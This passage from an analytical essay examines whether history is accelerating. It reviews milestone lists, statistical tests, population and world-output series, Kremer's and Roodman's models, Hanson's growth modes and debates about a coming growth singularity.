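The convergence date is much less robust. Bellina and colleagues refitted the hyperbola to the two lists Korotayev used, with a different technique that made the curve pass through one recent gap in each list.

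| List | Korotayev | Bellina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical milestones | 2029 | 2058, plus or minus 18 years |
| Panov's list | 2027 | 2016, plus or minus 3 years |

The new fits give dates 42 years apart instead of two, and one of those dates had already passed when Bellina and colleagues published it. They comment on the "ambiguity and arbitrariness" of such estimates and say the date depends strongly on where the data end.

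Part of the disagreement seems to come from a dating error. Modis's *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) lists the ages of his canonical milestones in years before 2000. Bellina and colleagues count the same ages back from 2020, which moves the internet milestone from 1995 to 2015. With the correct starting year, their method gives a convergence date of about 2038, which still leaves the two lists' dates 22 years apart.

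A fuller analysis would also have to account for different versions of the same dates. Modis's table puts the first complex cells at 2.1 billion years ago and the first flowering plants at 130 million, while Bellina and colleagues' copy gives 2 billion and 139 million. These differences have little effect on the slope, but they show how easily a "canonical" date can change between papers.

A test that combines several lists should allow for different rates among them. Lindqvist describes a pooled Laplace test that compares each system's events with the middle of its own observation period and adds up the results. In one of his examples, data on air conditioner breakdowns were inconsistent with a single constant failure rate for all the units, but consistent with a separate constant rate for each. The same could be true of lists of eras, since they use different timescales. A pooled test on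 Modis's thirteen sources would show whether events speed up within the individual sources, but nobody appears to have run one.

### Lists from other centuries

If Schmidhuber is right that memory creates the pattern, list-makers from different centuries should treat the same stretch of history differently. We can check this with old encyclopaedias and chronologies. This is a more general version of the test for a moving convergence date.

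Suppose an author in 1800 and another in 2000 both spread their entries evenly on a logarithmic scale. The years 1500 to 1700 are 100 to 300 years back for the first author, a factor of 3, and 300 to 500 years back for the second, a factor of 1.67. The number of entries is proportional to the logarithm of this factor, so the later author should have fewer than half as many entries for the same two centuries.

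The later encyclopaedia may be longer, so it is safer to compare two periods within each work. An even logarithmic spread predicts the following ratios:

| Year of writing | Entries for 1500–1700 divided by entries for 500 BC–AD 500 |
|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.9 |
| 2000 | 1.0 |

If authors apply a standard that doesn't depend on their own date, the ratio should stay the same. Educated Europeans already knew both periods in 1800, so later archaeological discoveries would have only a limited effect. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would be an obvious place to start. Its first edition appeared between 1768 and 1771, and its last printed version dates from 2010. Editors' interests also change for other reasons, such as the decline of the classics, so researchers would need several works and several pairs of periods.

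This test could measure how quickly a list-maker's attention declines as events get older, which is part of the exponent y. Isolated older schemes such as Bede's and Henry Adams's can't provide that measurement, and no systematic comparison of era lists from different centuries seems to exist.

In a related test, researchers fit a model to only the earlier milestones and then check whether it predicts the later ones. A successful prediction on a modern list is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose both sets of milestones with the same habits. A real test requires a list completed before the later period begins.

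Modis's 2002 forecasts come closest. The exponential version clearly failed, and the logistic version missed AI by ten years on his own dating. Bellina and colleagues also make forecasts, using the step-by-step version of their model. Based on the rate at the last known gap, the next milestone comes about 30 years after the internet, and the one after that about 20 years later. They date these to 2045 and 2065, but the correct starting year gives 2025 and 2045. The 2025 milestone would fall within two years of Modis's date for AI, which is little success for a paper from 2024, but the 2045 date is a proper prediction.

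### Simulating a history with a constant pace

A simulation can show whether loss and selection are strong enough to produce the observed pattern. It would start with an imaginary history in which nothing accelerates:

1. Generate events at a constant rate and give each one a random importance.
2. Remove events according to how likely their traces are to perish.
3. Let an imaginary list-maker choose fourteen of the rest, with some preference for recent events and some reluctance to pick two that are close together.
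4. Calculate W, k and any other measure of interest, and repeat the whole process thousands of times.

The first step is to generate random waits between events that occur at a constant rate. NIST's recipe is to take the natural logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1, change its sign and divide it by the rate. At a rate of one event per century, a random number of 0.5 gives a wait of 69 years and 0.05 gives 300 years.

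If only one simulated list in 1,000 looked as accelerated as Modis's, loss and selection at the assumed strength would be a poor explanation. If half of them did, his list would be no evidence of acceleration. The simulation should also include histories that really do accelerate, to show how often the test detects them. *Tests For An Increasing Trend In The Intensity Of A Poisson Process* uses this approach to compare several tests, including the Laplace test, on simulated events whose rates rise exponentially, as a power of time, or in other ways.

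The weak point is the choice of settings, because a forgetful enough imaginary list-maker can produce any amount of apparent acceleration. Researchers therefore have to use blind ratings or old encyclopaedias to estimate how strongly list-makers favour recent events, and physical evidence to estimate the rate of loss.

Researchers could also model the loss of evidence over time separately and correct a list of eras for it, as archaeologists do with radiocarbon dates, but the results would be very uncertain because such lists contain so few events. If traces from 40,000 years ago are 37 times as scarce as those from 1,000 years ago, the best estimate is that a single listed milestone from the older time stands for 37 events. But a count of one could arise by chance from an expected count of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the corrected figure could be anything from 1 to about 200. The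 correction would be useful with a pool of hundreds of events, provided that it used different rates of loss for stone tools, buildings and ideas.

Drawing random dates from a log-uniform distribution is a very simple simulation of this kind. It represents the combined result of loss and selection without estimating the strength of either. No one seems to have tried a full version on eras, which would simulate a history with no acceleration and apply measured rates of loss and selection.

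### Jumps or a smooth curve

The recorded rate could have jumped a few times and stayed level in between, although era compression is usually drawn as a smooth line. Engineers have change-point models for this pattern. *Repairable Systems Analysis*, a guide to software for reliability data, includes a piecewise Poisson model for detecting changes in how a system fails. The model assumes that the rate changes only at certain boundaries and is constant between them.

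Adding a boundary never makes the best fit worse, so the model needs a penalty for each one. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, amounts to subtracting half the natural logarithm of the number of events from the log-likelihood for each quantity the model estimates. With twelve events, that is 1.24 per quantity. Each boundary adds two quantities, its date and the size of the jump, so its penalty is about 2.5.

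The following table applies this to Modis's twelve milestones between fire and AI. The log-likelihood measures how well a model accounts for the dates, and with each extra unit the dates are about 2.7 times as probable under the model. Like the Laplace results, these figures are new calculations from his dates.

| Recorded rate | Best boundaries | Log-likelihood | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
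| Constant | none | −161.5 | −161.5 |
| One jump | agriculture | −130.1 | −132.5 |
| Two jumps | agriculture, industrial revolution | −120.9 | −125.8 |
| Proportional to one over age | none | −122.1 | −122.1 |

The model with two jumps has one milestone per 230,000 years before agriculture, one per 2,000 years until the industrial revolution, and one per 56 years since. These boundaries are sensible and were not specified in advance. The model fits slightly better than the smooth curve until the penalty for estimated parameters is applied, which puts the smooth curve ahead by a factor of about 40. The smooth curve has nothing to estimate once the endpoints and the vantage date are fixed. I would not call that result decisive on twelve deliberately spaced dates, and a milder penalty would narrow the gap.

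A serious test would also allow for errors in the dates. Modis estimates an error for each milestone from the spread of the events in its cluster, but he does not estimate systematic errors, such as a first find that is much too late. One way to include both is to let every date vary at random within its plausible range and refit the model each time. The overall slope would hardly change. Even if each date were typically wrong by a factor of two, the Laplace statistic on the log scale would usually shift by only about 0.2. The boundaries are more sensitive to such errors, because a new date for one milestone can move a jump by thousands of years.

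Change-point models could help with selection, but they do not appear to have been used on era lists. Forgetting and decay should change the recorded rate gradually with age, and the effect should shift with the date a list was compiled. If lists from 1900, 1950 and 2000 all showed a jump at the industrial revolution, fading memory would explain it poorly. A change in record-keeping could still produce a jump at a fixed date, so the spread of writing and printing would need separate checks.

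## Do measured quantities accelerate when no list of eras is used?

Researchers can estimate world population and world output without deciding what counts as an era. If both have grown faster and faster, history has accelerated in at least two respects.

But this evidence has to support more than one claim. Growth could be much faster now than 10,000 years ago without having sped up smoothly in between, and even if it did speed up smoothly, it might not continue to do so.

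### A doomsday in November 2026

The best-known early attempt ended with an exact date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, described world population with the formula

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains that they fitted it to 24 estimates for dates between the time of Christ and 1958. The curve is a hyperbola, like the one Korotayev fitted to the canonical milestones, and it becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* treated this as an earnest warning. The economist David Roodman thinks that the choice of a Friday the 13th shows they were joking.

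The mathematics was serious, however. Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* how this curve differs from exponential growth. If two villages each grow by 1 per cent a year, their combined population also grows by 1 per cent, whether or not they have any contact. On von Foerster's curve, a larger population grows at a higher percentage rate, so people must somehow help one another to multiply, for instance by copying each other's inventions.

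The forecast did well for a surprisingly long time. Willms notes that in 1994, about halfway to doomsday, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. But Roodman reports, in a less technical account for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, that the growth rate had already peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. So a curve can keep matching a total for decades after the process behind it has changed.

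According to *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017), the third to seventh billions of the world's population took 29, 15, 13, 12 and 13 years to add. Under the formula, they would have taken about 31, 16, 9, 6 and 4 years. The formula gives a population of about 205 billion for the start of 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

### More people, more ideas

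The economist Michael Kremer combined two old ideas in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) to offer a reason why population might have followed such a curve for so long. One is that technology limits how many people the land can feed. The other is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it.

Let N be the number of people and A the level of technology. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the last, so output is A × N^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Output per person is then A × N^(α − 1), which falls as the population grows. People multiply until it has fallen to the level of bare subsistence, m. At that point

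N = (A/m)^(1/(1 − α))

If α is one half, for example, doubling the level of technology quadruples the population.

Kremer then supposes that each person is equally likely to think of an improvement, so technology grows at a rate of g × N, where g is a constant. Putting the two steps together gives

growth rate of population = g × N / (1 − α)

Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, which produces von Foerster's curve and explains it. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years by fitting the growth rate as a power of the population. His model predicts a power of 1, and Roodman reports two of Kremer's estimates as 1.03 and 1.22.

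He also made a comparison that doesn't need a long series of dates. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. The Old World had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, off the Tasmanian coast. If more people produce more ideas, these regions should later have ranked in the same order by technology and population density. By about 1500 they broadly did. The Old World led, the Americas had farming and cities, mainland Australians had a wider range of tools than Tasmanians, and the population of Flinders Island had died out.

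This is better evidence than another list of milestones, because it compares places at the same date. Neither fading memory nor the vantage date can explain why the Americas had more people per square kilometre than Australia. If size made no difference, five regions would fall into this order by chance about once in 120 times.

But a large landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate, so it would probably have pulled ahead even if its people were no more inventive in total. Five regions are too few to separate these explanations. The comparison also can't show whether growth within any one region sped up smoothly.

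### How anyone knows the size of the ancient economy

The economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) produced the first estimates of world output for the past million years. He used Kremer's population figures and the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person, which then began in 1820, so he had to infer output per person for earlier dates.

Roodman describes how DeLong estimated ancient incomes. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when average income was higher, and each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more in average annual income. DeLong applied this relationship to ancient rates of population growth. Any acceleration in his output series before 1820 therefore comes from the population series and isn't separate evidence.

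Roodman's own series relies only slightly less on this step. He used Maddison's later estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier. For the dates in between, he let income rise and fall with population. As he points out, average income in his series therefore falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

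So nearly everything depends on the population figures. Most of those before 1500 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that Maddison also drew heavily on it for that period. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones as saying "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," which suggests that some of their figures were guesses.

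Other authors' totals seldom differ from these by more than 30 per cent, but Roodman explains that these authors have long copied and adjusted one another's figures. DeLong warns in his notes, in a copy hosted by Equitable Growth, that such agreement doesn't make the estimates correct. Kurzweil's fifteen lists had the same weakness.

The oldest numbers are less reliable. One paper puts the human population between 1 million and 500,000 years ago at about 500,000, but Roodman found that the area and density it gives multiply to 9.65 million. For later periods he uses error margins from a database built for climate research, which are 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

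Measured totals still have the advantage of not requiring the equal-importance assumption. If an era is defined as the time the population took to double, every step is equal by definition. The table applies this definition to DeLong's figures, assuming steady growth between his dates. Its last two end dates come from modern population estimates.

| World population | Approximate dates | Years to double |
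|---|---|---|
| 4 to 32 million (three doublings) | 10,000–2600 BC | 2,500 each |
| 32 to 64 million | 2600–800 BC | 1,800 |
| 64 to 128 million | 800–230 BC | 570 |
| 128 to 256 million | 230 BC–AD 920 | 1,150 |
| 256 to 512 million | 920–1590 | 670 |
| 512 million to 1 billion | 1590–1820 | 230 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 1820–1920 | 100 |
| 2 to 4.1 billion | 1920–1975 | 55 |
| 4.1 to 8.2 billion | 1975–2025 | 50 |

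The doublings get much shorter, with one exception around the time of the Roman Empire, though that exception may not be real. If the population in the year 1 was 113 million instead of DeLong's 170 million, which is well within the margin of error, growth was about equal in the thousand years before and the thousand years after. Eras defined in this way have now begun to lengthen, and this change is more reliable. At a growth rate of 1 per cent a year, about the rate in 2020, the next doubling would take 70 years.

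The claim that growth is faster now than it was 10,000 years ago holds even if the data miss some settlements and include some wrong estimates. If population had always grown by 1 per cent a year to reach today's 8.3 billion, there would have been only two people in about 200 BC. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019. If it had always doubled every 19 years, it could have supported no more than four million people at subsistence level in 1725. There were far more people than that at both dates, so growth must have been much slower for nearly all of history.

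### Hunting, farming and industry

It is harder to say whether growth sped up smoothly. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that it sped up in stages. He modified DeLong's series, extended it back two million years, and found that three "growth modes" describe it well. Each mode has a fixed doubling time and is roughly a hundred times faster than the last.

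The version of May 2000, a revision of Hanson (1998), gives these figures:

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The date of 2020 for industry looks like a mistake, but it follows from how Hanson combines the modes. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new, the total is

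(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The economy switches abruptly from one mode to the next when a is large, but when a is close to zero, the new mode speeds up growth long before it becomes the larger of the two. In Hanson's best fit, a is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for the same land, and 0.094 for industry, which developed alongside farming. The industrial revolution therefore lasts for centuries.

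These modes fit the data with an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The hyperbola has fewer adjustable parameters, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Growth modes are still eras in one sense, because Hanson decided how many to allow. When he simply added the modes together, he needed four. The extra one began in 1730, doubled every 58 years and had no obvious meaning, and he marked it with two question marks. But a mode has to appear as a growth rate in a measured quantity, so it can be shown wrong by the data, as a change-point model could be.

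His model also predicted that in 2020, with farming and industry contributing equally, output would be growing at the average of their two rates and doubling every 12 or 13 years. But the latest doubling, up to 2019, took 19 years.

The pattern's main weakness is that it rests on so few transitions. Farming grew 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. A standard 95 per cent prediction interval for the next ratio, based on these two, runs from about 0.5 to nearly 70,000, so the next mode could plausibly be slower than industry. Hanson adds a third ratio by counting the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode. From these ratios he calculates that output in the next mode would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which he calls a remarkably precise estimate. But brain size isn't output, and three numbers can easily lie close together by chance.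 In the abstract of the later version, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

### Adding luck to the hyperbola

A smooth hyperbola may also fit poorly because it leaves no room for accidents. If a plague delays growth by a century, everything that follows shifts too. Roodman therefore built a model in which chance events accumulate:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

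Here Y is world output, s measures how much people reinvest in future growth, and δ is usually negative because buildings decay and people forget skills. The important number is B. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy, and growth is exponential on average. If B is 1, the growth term is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. Any B above 0 allows output to become infinite at a finite date.

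Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on data from 10,000 BC to 2019, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling the size of the economy therefore multiplies the main growth term by about 1.5. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* got a similar result from DeLong's series, equivalent to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

He then used the model to simulate 10,000 alternative histories, which all start with the same small economy but differ in their luck. In one of the histories he plots, the economy takes off by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't done so by AD 5000. The real figures mostly fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Some agreement is to be expected, since he had fitted the model to those same figures.

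In simulations starting from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the runs, and the estimated chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, because inventions take time to spread, resources are limited, and people change their behaviour as circumstances change. He reads the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and in one of his simulations the economy uses up its natural resources and collapses.

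A fairer test is to fit the model only to earlier data and see how well it predicts the next figure. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations based on data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, although by then the model had been fitted to data that included the earlier growth. Since 1990 the figures have been unusually low compared with the model's predictions. If the model were right, high and low values would be mixed at random, so the industrial revolution and the recent slowdown both look like real departures from it.

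The model has more trouble with longer periods. When Roodman started the simulations at one million years ago, the chance of humanity never taking off was 98 per cent. The model also fits income per person badly. In half of the simulations income becomes infinite by 6600 BC, because actual income stayed nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose sharply.

### One jump or a long climb?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel concluded that the data contain very little evidence of a long, smooth acceleration. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth did rise in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he argued that a single transition at that time explains the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth that began with farming. The archaeological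 estimates he considered most reliable were weak evidence against the hyperbolic pattern.

He also doubts Kremer's mechanism. With more recent data for one of its key numbers, the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth. His reading on the history of agriculture suggests that innovation explains less of pre-modern growth than Kremer supposed.

In a reply beneath Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the first 1,500 years AD are too noisy to show whether growth was speeding up. Discarding them removes some of the best evidence against smooth acceleration, as well as some evidence for it. He gave more weight to the better figures since 1500, and thought that a series of three fixed growth rates fit them terribly. Such a series ought to fit better than a simple hyperbola, because it has more numbers to adjust.

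Christiano distrusted the archaeological estimates too. They rely on counts of radiocarbon dates, and people who change how they live may leave more or fewer datable remains even if their population stays the same. The loss of older remains also makes the counts harder to interpret.

Part of Garfinkel's argument concerns strict proportionality, which is a B of 1. Evidence against it wouldn't rule out acceleration, because growth with Roodman's B of 0.55 also speeds up towards a finite date. But Roodman's check for errors in the ancient data doesn't resolve Garfinkel's objection. Multiplying the oldest figures by about 2.7 moved the date from 2047 to 2043, and dividing them by the same factor moved it to 2050. In each case he shifted all the old figures in the same direction, whereas separate errors could make growth look too fast in one millennium and too slow in the next.

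Nielsen takes the most extreme opposing view, claiming that population and output have followed unbroken hyperbolas for two million years and that there was never an industrial take-off to explain. His main evidence is a plot of one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. But the plot compresses the period in dispute, because the growth from one to seven billion people takes up only about a tenth of its height.

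His formulas are also less accurate than he suggests. His population formula gives 115 million people for the year 1, about a third below DeLong's figure. His curve for world output becomes infinite in 1979, yet he writes that growth has stayed close to the curve since growth began to slow around 1950.

The data since 1500 are good enough to show that growth rose over several centuries rather than within a generation. Hanson's fits are consistent with this, since he needed either a very gradual transition to industry or an extra mode from 1730. For the period before 1500, nobody can reliably tell a slow acceleration from thousands of years of uneven growth with no trend. Even violent booms and collapses would mostly cancel out when growth is measured over intervals of a millennium or more.

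### Will growth keep speeding up?

Kremer's feedback works only if more output leads to more people, and that link has weakened nearly everywhere. Roodman cites UN figures showing that the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. Output has slowed less than population, partly because poorer countries such as China have been catching up. But according to AI Impacts, growth has fallen well behind the old trend and has been slowing over the last half-century. In the United States, output per person has grown fairly steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7 per cent a year.

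Feedback could continue without a growing population if people invest in technology. Roodman illustrates the feedback with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each input then grows by four units, from 2 to 6. The inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology improves at a fixed rate, as in the standard growth models of the 1950s, growth doesn't accelerate in this way. Roodman argues that these models produce steady growth only because economists assume it.

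The convergence dates that people have calculated from population and output don't inspire much confidence.

| Calculation | Data end in | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|
| Population, von Foerster and colleagues | 1958 | 2026 |
| Population, Roodman | 2019 | 2175 |
| Output, Hanson's hyperbola | about 2000 | 2004 |
| Output, Roodman's method with DeLong's series | 2000 | 2022 |
| Output, Roodman | 2000 | 2031 |
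| Output, Roodman | 2019 | 2047 |

Extending Roodman's series by 19 years made his projected date 16 years later, because growth after 2000 was slower than his model predicted. This resembles the moving date that critics suspect in lists of milestones, but it doesn't come from a list-maker's perspective. The projected date also isn't always close. AI Impacts finds that growth between the years 0 and 500 pointed to a date between 1700 and 2000, more than a thousand years later. However, those growth rates are modern reconstructions, with all the problems of the early data.

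*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) suggests an even less dramatic pattern for productivity. It finds strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, which is how much people produce from given quantities of labour and capital, grows by a steady amount rather than by a steady percentage, as economists usually assume. If an index of productivity rises by 2 points a year, growth is 2 per cent when the index stands at 100 but only 1 per cent when it reaches 200.

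An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022), applied the idea to the more distant past and found that productivity followed a series of straight lines, rising by a fixed amount each year, with that amount changing from time to time. If so, percentage growth in productivity would have jumped a few times and slowly declined in between. Productivity is only one part of output, so this doesn't contradict the long-run rise in total growth, but it counts against treating acceleration as the normal state of a modern economy.

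People who expect growth to speed up again mostly rely on arguments about artificial intelligence. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that standard growth models typically predict an explosion if machines can replace workers very effectively, because people can then use economic output to build more workers. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that this argument survives Garfinkel's criticism, though it would lose some support if past growth did not fit the feedback pattern. It adds that if history were instead a series of separate growth modes, a faster one could still follow. Neither view of the past shows when growth might speed up, and a better estimate of the population in Roman times would not help much in predicting the date.
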